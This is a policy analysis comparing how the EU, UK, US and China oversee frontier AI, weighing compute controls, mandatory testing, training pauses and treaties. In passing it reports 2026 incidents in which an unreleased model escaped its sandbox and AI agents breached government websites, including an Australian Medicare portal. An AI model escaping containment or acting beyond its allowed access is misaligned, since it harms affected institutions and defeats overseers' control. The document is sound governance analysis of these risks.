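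On 21 September 2026 Australia joined more than 20 countries in a call for control of frontier AI that the Finnish president and the Norwegian prime minister had started, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push*. The United States and China did not sign it, according to Dynamic Business' *What the OpenAI apology to parliament means for your business*. These two governments have the most direct power over leading developers. Four days later the two agreed on a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue, as Axios (September 2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. The channel could matter in a crisis, but it does not commit either side to restrict its own companies.

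OpenAI did more than any government to coordinate the response to the 2026 incidents. Information Age reports that the company notified over 100 organisations around the world that its agents had affected them. In September it said that it was working with dozens of regulators on these issues and would publish its own framework for reporting them, according to MLex's *OpenAI reworks framework to report AI-breakout cyberattacks* (2026). OpenAI knew about all the cases it had found and decided when to tell each government, so a regulator in one country could learn about its own case without knowing whether it was part of a pattern.

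### The four jurisdictions compared

The table summarises present capacity for each function.

| Jurisdiction | Function | Present capacity | Evidence | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Learning | Can demand documents and test models | Requests to more than 30 companies since August 2026 | Relies on companies' answers; unclear reach over unreleased models |
| EU | Binding rules | Duties for all general-purpose models, stricter above 10^25 operations | Duties in force since August 2025 | Reporting covers only serious incidents |
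| EU | Enforcement | Fines up to 3% of turnover; can restrict access | No public fine or order in the first four months | Long procedures |
| EU | Coordination | Reaches foreign firms through its market | Requests to Chinese companies | No hold on firms that stay out of the market |
| UK | Learning | Skilled testing of unreleased models | Tests of GPT-6 Astra | Needs the developer's consent |
| UK | Binding rules | None written for frontier models | No bill in the government's September 2026 update | Needs a new Act |
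| UK | Enforcement | Older laws on privacy and online safety | Ofcom's investigation into X | Covers uses of AI, hardly its development |
| UK | Coordination | Joint testing with other institutes | Tests with the US in late 2024 | Cannot bind foreign companies |
| US | Learning | Voluntary tests; FTC can demand documents | Testing agreements since 2024 | No federal duty to report incidents |
| US | Binding rules | State laws only | California's law since January 2026; New York's from January 2027 | Federal challenge to state laws |
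| US | Enforcement | FTC and state attorneys general | FTC investigation confirmed in September 2026 | Accord unenforceable; small state penalties |
| US | Coordination | Direct authority over many leading developers | Incident channel with China | Stayed out of the 20-country call |
| China | Learning | Assessment and filing before public launch | Filing duty since 2023 | Focus on content; research models exempt |
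| China | Binding rules | Separate rules for each kind of service | Five sets of rules from 2022 to 2026 | Little on dangerous abilities |
| China | Enforcement | Can suspend services; frequent campaigns | More than 3,500 products, by the regulator's count | Outsiders cannot check the results |
| China | Coordination | Direct authority over Chinese developers | Incident channel with the US | Stayed out of the 20-country call |

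### Two readings of the audit

Critics can read these entries as evidence that governments are badly under-equipped. The Australian government learned of a breach of its own website from the company responsible. Britain has the best-documented testing team of the four but cannot require any tests. The United States is home to many of the leading developers, but its federal government has only a voluntary accord. Rebecca Johnson, an expert on AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, says in The Straits Times that Australia has no federal oversight of AI models. A shortage of skilled people may also limit what a new law can do. When the Australian government announced plans in November for a regulator and mandatory reporting, the head of the Australian Computer Society asked where it would find the people to carry them out, Information Age reports.

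Others think existing law and voluntary access already achieve a good deal. Virkkunen says the EU has enough tools to deal with AI systems that escape control. She told an interviewer that a company that calls its own system very dangerous should not put it on the market, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. Within a month of receiving its powers, the AI Office had questioned companies on several continents. Italy used a law older than ChatGPT to get changes to it in four weeks. Australia had no law aimed at frontier AI, but OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologized in person and told the parliamentary inquiry in October that the company would now notify affected parties immediately. British testers measured how often a powerful model would attack the wrong targets, which a regulator with strong legal powers but no engineers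 could not have done.

The two sides partly disagree about what counts as capacity. Virkkunen means the Commission's powers, which are extensive, while critics mean its results, which can fall short of capacity for many reasons, including that the powers are new. The AI Office's first year of enforcement will provide better evidence. If by August 2027 the office has received full answers from the most advanced developers and tested at least one model itself, Virkkunen's claim will look much stronger. If a company has refused and the office has not acted, the critics will have a good case.

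It is also hard to tell how much voluntary cooperation is due to governments. OpenAI may have apologised in Sydney because it feared new laws (the shadow of hierarchy) or because it wanted to keep Australian customers. The company limited its cooperation even when it was contrite, as its chief executive, Sam Altman, declined to appear before the inquiry. Developers have allowed testing that took some time and caused them some embarrassment, but there is much less evidence of whether they would give up a profitable model if a government asked.

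The evidence favours Virkkunen's view for products on sale in a large market, where the seller has revenue to lose. For models that a company uses only internally, the critics are closer to the truth. Those models caused the Medicare breach, and OpenAI itself decided when to pause them in 2026.

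## What governments could steer in frontier AI

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic decided for themselves when to pause and resume training a model. A government would have a say in such decisions only if it first changed some of the conditions it works under. It could require access for outside evaluators, control computing power, acquire a legal power to halt training, join an international agreement on the pace of AI development, or take ownership of the laboratories. The goal, as for present capacity, is to stop dangerous behaviour by a frontier model before it does serious harm. The deadline is the end of 2028, about two years away.

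### Compulsory access for outside evaluators

British and American testers examine unreleased models only with the developer's consent, so making these tests mandatory would require a change in the law. The idea has some support in the industry. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (June 2026), OpenAI asks Congress to make the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) permanent and fund it properly. Under its proposal, once CAISI has enough expertise, the most capable models would have to go through its evaluation before public release.

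Under this plan CAISI could recommend fixes but could not block a release. It would have a fixed time for each evaluation, and if it ran late for lack of staff or equipment, the developer could release the model without penalty. The law's effect would therefore depend on the agency's size. If CAISI could finish eight evaluations a year and developers submitted twelve models, they could legally release four of them untested.

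Britain's institute was testing unreleased models about a year after its founding, so a government with money can build a team fairly quickly. Passing the law may take longer. Winter and Bullock (2026) note in *Radical Optionality* that Congress enacted only 27 laws in 2023. An American requirement could be operating by the end of 2028 if Congress passed it in 2027, which is optimistic. The European Commission can already test models, so the main gap in the EU is unreleased models.

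Compulsory access would let testers choose which version of a model they examine and how long they keep it. But a rule that covers only the period before public release would not apply to a company's internal use of its models. The model that breached the Australian Medicare portal on 18 June was internal. OpenAI's blueprint, published 16 days earlier, would make companies report critical incidents involving "deployed models", which covers the Medicare case only if internal use counts as deployment. The blueprint also proposes periodic assessments by certified outsiders, which would include powerful internal systems.

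Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposes that companies assess risks every time they begin to train a new frontier model or to use one internally. Outside evaluators would work inside each company with roughly the access an employee has, much as bank supervisors work inside banks.

Frequent changes to a model would make any single test less useful. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, observes that developers already adjust their models' weights almost weekly, and that future models may learn continuously. Evaluators who stay inside a company can follow these changes better than an outside laboratory that receives one copy, though they may also come to adopt the company's views.

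### Control of computing power

Developers need data, algorithms and compute to train a model, and people to put them together. Governments have the best hold on compute, because it runs on physical chips. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, give four reasons:

- Chips are detectable. Training a frontier model takes thousands of them in a data centre that needs a lot of power and cooling. Only about 140 data centres of the largest class, above 100 megawatts, existed in 2023.
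- They are excludable. Whoever holds a chip can disconnect a user, and two users cannot run the same chip at full capacity at once. Anyone can copy a published algorithm.
- They are countable, and their speed and memory are measurable.
- Few firms make them. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. Nvidia designs over 90% of the graphics chips used in data centres.

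Sastry and colleagues rate the other inputs, and the trained model itself, on the same properties:

| | Compute | Data | Algorithms | People | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectable | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludable | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Countable | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Few suppliers | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

These ratings are the researchers' judgements, not measurements. They explain why chips resemble enriched uranium more than software does, and why control becomes harder once developers have used the chips to train a model.

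Governments mostly do not know who is training which AI models. The quickest remedy is to require developers and cloud companies to report large training runs. The Biden administration proposed such a rule for developers, and Winter and Bullock estimate that it would have required about five companies to send one email every few months. The government abandoned the proposal after President Trump revoked the executive order behind it. A similar rule could probably take effect within a year where a legal basis exists.

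Stronger controls would take longer, and few could be in place by 2028. Sastry and colleagues discuss chips that limit how many other chips they can connect to, and chips that would run a risky training job only if several parties approved it. Some of these ideas still need basic research, and any new design would reach data centres only as companies replaced their old chips.

Even with reporting, a government would see less than the list of properties suggests. Some data centres may be underground or inside other industrial sites. Satellite images do not show which programs a data centre runs, and most data centres also do work unrelated to AI. Owners would have to monitor their customers to find out, which threatens privacy.

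American export controls are the longest-running test of using compute to steer AI. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China. Ball thinks the controls worked reasonably well but gives several reasons to expect less from them over time. Smugglers moved chips into China, and within about two years the US government had widened a narrow restriction into a plan covering data centres around the world. The agency in charge lacked money and modern computers. China also invested more in making its own chips, and if it succeeds the controls will stop working against it.

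### How a threshold decays

Laws often use compute to decide which models they cover, as the AI Act does with its threshold of 10^25 operations. But better algorithms reach the same ability with fewer operations. If algorithms improve *g*-fold a year, the compute needed after *t* years for an ability that once needed *C*₀ is

*C*(*t*) = *C*₀ / *g*^*t*.

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimated in 2024 that algorithms for language models had improved about threefold a year. Ball gives a rate on the order of 400% a year, which is fivefold if read literally. The table starts from 10^25 operations and adds a sixfold rate as a fast case. The last column assumes a 90-day training run on chips that each do 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, roughly what an Nvidia H100, announced in 2022, achieves.

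| Yearly improvement | Operations needed after 1 year | After 2 years | Chips needed after 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10^25 | 10^25 | 3,200 |
| 3-fold | 3.3 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^24 | 360 |
| 5-fold | 2 × 10^24 | 4 × 10^23 | 130 |
| 6-fold | 1.7 × 10^24 | 2.8 × 10^23 | 90 |

If the compute needed for a given ability falls six-fold each year, a model with the ability the legislators had in mind would need less than 3% of the threshold two years later. It would also be much harder to find, since the 90 chips it needs would fit in a few racks in an ordinary office building. This calculation treats ability as one quantity, but the compute needed for a particular dangerous skill may fall faster or more slowly than average. Leading companies also keep some of their methods secret, which slows the fall for everyone else.

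A fixed threshold can be too high to catch a danger, but it can also become too low. As chips get cheaper, more companies train models above it, and Ball expects it eventually to burden small firms whose models are not near the frontier.

Thresholds based on money have the same weakness. California's bill SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. A few months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model. Winter and Bullock report that the final training run for its base model apparently cost less than $6 million. That figure leaves out earlier research and failed attempts, so the full cost was higher, but the bill's threshold was also based on the cost of training.

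An agency could lower the threshold every year, which is why Winter and Bullock want agencies to define "frontier model" instead of having a number fixed in statute. The AI Act already allows this. But each cut would cover more companies and eventually universities, and Sastry and colleagues advise governments to leave small-scale computing alone. If an agency refused to lower the threshold below 10^24 operations, an ability that needs 10^25 today would fall below it after about 25 months at the three-fold rate, or 15 months at the six-fold rate.

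Ball suggests regulating companies instead of models. A rule for any developer that spends heavily on frontier research would cover all its models, including small and internal ones, regardless of how it trained them. It would miss a newcomer that reached the frontier cheaply.

### The lead over open-weight models

Most people who want a powerful model can wait for a developer to publish the weights of an equally good one instead of training their own. In 2024, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models were about a year behind the best closed ones. In October 2025, it estimated an average lag of about three months on its index of general ability. In January 2026, it found that Chinese models, the best of which are mostly open-weight, had trailed American models by an average of seven months since 2023. These estimates use different models and measures, so they do not show that the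 lag shrank and then grew.

All of these lags are shorter than the 15 to 25 months in the threshold example. If a government stopped an American company from releasing a dangerous model, people elsewhere might be able to download a comparable one within a year. The government could use that time to warn hospitals or repair software, but it would have to start at once.

A state can also forbid its own developers from publishing model weights, though it cannot stop foreign developers from doing so. Ball thinks that in 2025 the benefits of open-weight frontier models probably outweighed the added risk, but accepts that this could change.

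### A power to halt training

OpenAI showed in 2026 that a company can slow its own AI development. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, August 2026) reported that the company had paused frontier training and shifted resources towards safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (Axios, August 2026) put one part of that pause at two weeks.

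OpenAI again stopped training its newest models in September, hours after saying it was investigating how its agents had behaved on American government websites. According to Teknisk Ukeblad's *OpenAI stanser trening av de nyeste KI-modellene*, the company said it would resume only once it was confident in additional safeguards, and that it expected to need more pauses as the technology developed.

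Anthropic then delayed its next model without an incident prompting it. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that the company postponed pretraining, the longest and most expensive stage, from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Dozens of engineers moved from improving the models to safety and security work. Smaller research projects continued, and Amodei said these would make up for part of the delay.

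In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) argued that companies should improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks could keep up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) turned this argument into principles for a law. One principle concerns recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors without human involvement. For 60 to 90 days after training a much more capable model, a company could not use it to help develop the next frontier models, except for safety work. A qualified agency could extend this period.

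Anthropic has adopted a voluntary waiting period of 14 days. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls this hopelessly inadequate. He supposes that, once self-improvement takes off, six more generations of models might be enough to reach a dangerous level. Six 14-day waits add up to 84 days, while six of the proposed legal waits, at 60 to 90 days each, would add up to about a year to a year and a half. If METR's time horizon doubles every four months, it grows by about 8% in 14 days, 27% in six weeks, and 41% to 67% in 60 to 90 days. A waiting period would not prevent all of that growth, because engineers could keep working with older models.

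The pauses show that a company can stop a training run quickly and survive commercially for at least some weeks. They are weaker evidence about what a state could do, because each company chose the timing, length and exceptions, and could resume on its own judgement. No outsider could check that the work had stopped. The scientists' moratorium of 1974 was similar in this respect, but the companies have far more money at stake. Anthropic announced its delay eleven days after a stock market listing that raised $81.3 billion, and nobody knows how long its new shareholders would accept a slower pace.

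A state could compel a pause only if the law let an agency stop a particular training run, release or internal use. Amodei proposes this power for models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. He prefers such thresholds to limits on compute but gives no values for them, so an agency such as CAISI would have to work them out. OpenAI's blueprint leaves release decisions to developers.

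British embryo licensing took 21 months from the introduction of the bill to the first licences. A government that introduced an AI bill in early 2027 could plausibly have a working power by the end of 2028, if it hired engineers while legislators debated. It could fairly easily verify that a known data centre had obeyed an order to stop. It would find it harder to compel a company to look for faults as thoroughly as OpenAI did when it reviewed billions of agent runs, because a company that expects to be ordered to stop whenever it finds a problem has a reason not to look.

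A government's power over training would weaken as training methods changed. Companies now get much of a model's ability from work after pretraining, and Ball reports that rules written before this shift would have missed leading models. If a model learned continuously, an agency would have no single run to stop. Training could also be spread over many small sites, though as of 2025 only modestly capable models had been trained this way.

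Some critics want to stop development altogether. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, calls a full stop infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build such systems first and because he believes companies can build AI safely. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks Amodei asserts more than he argues and that even Anthropic's practices are far from good enough.

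### An international agreement on pace

A national halt leaves other countries free to continue. An agreement on pace would need at least the United States and China, and each would have to believe it could catch the other cheating. Suppose a state gains *G* from secretly training a forbidden model and loses *L* if others discover it. If discovery has probability *p*, cheating does not pay when

*p* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *G*, or *p* > *G* / (*G* + *L*).

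To deter a secret project, the chance of discovery (*p*) has to exceed 75% if the gain (*G*) is three times the loss (*L*), but only 25% if the loss is three times the gain. Nobody can measure *G* or *L* for advanced AI, but a state that expects a decisive military advantage will be deterred only by a very high chance of discovery. Sastry and colleagues suggest an international registry of AI chips, and better knowledge of where chips are would make a secret project harder to hide. The chance of discovery falls, however, as the compute needed for a given ability falls.

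American and Chinese officials already have a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue, but neither covers the pace of AI development. Amodei wants the two countries to coordinate on safety while the United States keeps its export controls, which gives China a reason to distrust the offer. OpenAI suggests that the network of national AI institutes develop shared methods for measuring progress and checking safeguards. States would need these methods before they could sign a verifiable agreement.

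Ball wrote in 2025 that there was no path to global governance of advanced AI, because the main powers were in conflict and no one knew how to police the rules without worldwide surveillance. Winter and Bullock say a treaty prohibiting frontier development has no realistic chance in the near future. The Montreal Protocol came 13 years after the danger was discovered, and industry found substitutes for the chemicals it covered. Governments would probably reach a verified agreement on the pace of frontier development by the end of 2028 only after a serious accident.

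### State ownership of the laboratories

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, predicted that the American government would take over the development of the most advanced AI, perhaps in 2027 or 2028, and forbid private companies to work on it. He compared this effort to the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs.

To steer frontier AI, governments would need to change who owns the laboratories, and a determined government can do that quickly. President Woodrow Wilson took control of most American railways within days in December 1917. Paying for the laboratories would be harder, since the $81.3 billion that investors paid in Anthropic's listing bought only part of one company. The state would also need to keep the researchers, who could resign. Google gave up a military contract, Project Maven, after its employees protested.

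A government that owned an AI laboratory could stop any project without a court case and read every internal report, rather than depend on what a company chose to reveal. But it would also be the laboratory's regulator, and a state that took over a laboratory to stay ahead of China might be less willing to pause than a company that feared lawsuits. Foreign developers would still publish models. Winter and Bullock expect a rushed takeover to go badly, because the government would be attempting an extremely complex project at the last minute.

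### Building capacity before restricting anything

Winter and Bullock propose a strategy they call "radical optionality", in which a government avoids heavy regulation for now but spends on the information, staff and legal powers it would need to regulate well later. They assume that AI as transformative as the Industrial Revolution may arrive within ten years, that nobody knows what its abilities, benefits and risks will be, and that its military uses will require some government oversight. They also assume that the institutions take years to build, so a government that waits for proof will start too late.

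In the terms used earlier, the strategy raises steering potential while leaving present policy largely as it is. Winter and Bullock recommend these measures:

- Companies would publish general safety information and report sensitive details to a secure government office. Auditors would later check both.
- Employees could report serious dangers to the government even when the company has broken no law.
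- Governments would test models themselves and pay for a wider field of independent testers.
- Security standards would protect model weights against theft, since a government cannot control a system that a foreign power has copied.
- Agencies would hire more experts than they currently need and keep a reserve of outside specialists for emergencies.
- Legislators could write conditional rules that take effect only when a specified event occurs, for instance when a test finds a particular dangerous ability.

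Conditional rules shorten the lag because legislators settle the argument before the event. They still require someone to predict which event matters.

The proposal is "radical" in its budget, since Winter and Bullock want governments to spend almost without limit on such measures, even if there is a 95% chance that the money spent on any one of them is wasted. A programme that costs $1 billion and has a 5% chance of helping is worth its cost in expectation if the help would be worth more than $20 billion. If the stakes are as large as they assume, almost any useful programme passes this test. But engineers who understand frontier models are also scarce, and a government that hires them for one purpose cannot use them for another.

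Waiting can also weaken a government's position, because the technology may grow faster than the agency does. Some decisions cannot be reversed, such as publishing a model's weights, which no later law can recall. The strategy works best for choices that will still be open when the government is ready, such as how to license data centres.

### Four designs compared

OpenAI's blueprint and Ball's private governance plan both aim to build expertise, but they give the decisive role to different people. In Ball's plan, a public commission licenses several private bodies that set safety standards and audit developers once a year. Developers join voluntarily and in return receive a safe harbour, meaning that victims cannot sue them under tort law (the law of compensation for harm) when a customer misuses a model. Developers lose this protection if they were reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.

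| | Radical optionality | OpenAI's blueprint | Ball's private governance | Amodei's principles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks models | Agencies and independent auditors | CAISI and assessors it certifies | Competing private bodies with a public licence | Agencies or licensed outsiders, with evaluators inside companies |
| Is it compulsory? | Yes for reporting | Yes for the most capable models | No | Yes for frontier companies |
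| Can anyone block a model? | Only under a later law | No | No, but a company can lose its legal protection | Yes, including training and internal use |
| What happens to state laws | They stay until a federal rule replaces them | A federal law replaces those on frontier safety | States or Congress can adopt the plan | Federal law sets a minimum |

The disagreement over state laws matters because Congress legislates so rarely. Winter and Bullock oppose removing state rules before a federal rule exists. OpenAI also puts the federal framework first, but its plan would bar states from adding to that framework even if it were weak. Amodei would let states add to a weak framework.

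Competition between private bodies could make them faster and more inventive than a single agency, but it could also reward the most lenient one. Ball proposes a collective penalty. If a private body is negligent, the commission can revoke its licence, and every developer it certified loses its protection from lawsuits. Developers would then avoid careless bodies. But the commission might hesitate to use such a broad penalty, because careful companies would lose their protection along with the careless one.

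Ball's safe harbour covers misuse by customers. It leaves companies liable for what their internal models do, such as breaking out of a test and harming strangers. His plan would therefore have done little directly about the Medicare breach, though the private standards could include rules for internal testing. Winter and Bullock also point out that his commission would need skilled staff to judge the private bodies, so private governance reduces the need for public expertise but doesn't remove it.

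### Objections and replies

Critics of stronger government powers fear that officials will misuse them. Winter and Bullock take this seriously, and accuse the American government of abusing powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime emergencies to punish Anthropic over a contract dispute. They therefore leave expanded emergency powers off their list, suggest that governments use only AI systems that refuse illegal orders, and rely on oversight by elected politicians. Their reply is convincing for testing and reporting, which give officials knowledge more than control. It is much weaker for a power to halt training, because a government could use it against a company it dislikes. It is weakest for state ownership, which would leave no independent developer.

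Companies may also capture their regulator. Ball explains that this can happen without corruption, when officials know less than the firms and come to rely on them. He adds that other groups, such as lawyers and doctors who fear competition from AI, would lobby a central regulator to restrict AI. In a private body, he would limit the number of experts from the industry and require them to sell their shares. A public agency could adopt the same rules. OpenAI and Amodei both propose laws that would apply to their own companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, and each company could gain if the rules burdened its rivals more. That is a reason to examine the details of their proposals, although OpenAI's plan to let untested models through when CAISI runs late would be suspect whoever had proposed it.

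Of the objections, Winter and Bullock worry most about lost innovation. They accept that excessive regulation of nuclear power caused many deaths by prolonging air pollution from other fuels. They also contrast the hands-off American approach to the early internet with a 1992 law on home audio recording, which the personal computer soon made largely obsolete. They reply that reporting and testing cost companies little. Halting training does more harm, since it delays the medicines and other benefits that Amodei himself expects, though he thinks progress would still seem fast. Nobody has measured the loss from either company's pause.

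A country that slows down alone may also lose its lead. If American models are seven months ahead of Chinese ones, a six-week delay would use up about a fifth of the lead, and a complete halt of 90 days would use up about 40%. If the lead is only three months, as estimated for open-weight models, 90 days would use up all of it. Amodei replies that export controls can preserve enough of a lead to slow down safely. Whether they can depends on how well the controls work and on China's progress with its own chips. His argument supports short pauses better than long ones, and it is of little use to a country such as Britain or Australia, whose companies are not in the lead.

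### How well supported each claim is

Each claim in the table is about what would happen by the end of 2028 if its condition were met.

| Condition | Claimed result | Support | Main evidence | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law requires access for evaluators | Testers examine most frontier models at home before release | Good | British and American testing; industry support | Enough staff; access to internal models |
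| Companies must report large training runs | Government knows of most runs above 10^25 operations on its territory | Fairly good | Large data centres, few chip makers | A rule that has operated; ways to check reports |
| Threshold stays at 10^25 operations | Law still covers any new model with the abilities that needed 10^25 in 2026 | Poor | Three-fold to six-fold yearly gains point the other way | Measurements for particular dangerous abilities |
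| Agency may halt training | It can stop a known run at a domestic company within days | Moderate | OpenAI's and Anthropic's pauses | A case in which a state gave the order |
| Agency may halt training | It keeps the same ability from the public for more than a year | Weak | Open-weight lag of three months to a year | Control over foreign developers |
| United States and China agree on pace | Each can detect serious cheating | Weak | Concentrated chip production | A tested method of verification |
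| State takes over the laboratories | Models become safer | Very weak | Direct control over decisions | Any comparable case; a reason to expect caution |
| Government builds staff and information first | It responds faster and better when a danger appears | Moderate | The British institute's first years | A comparison with governments that did not prepare |
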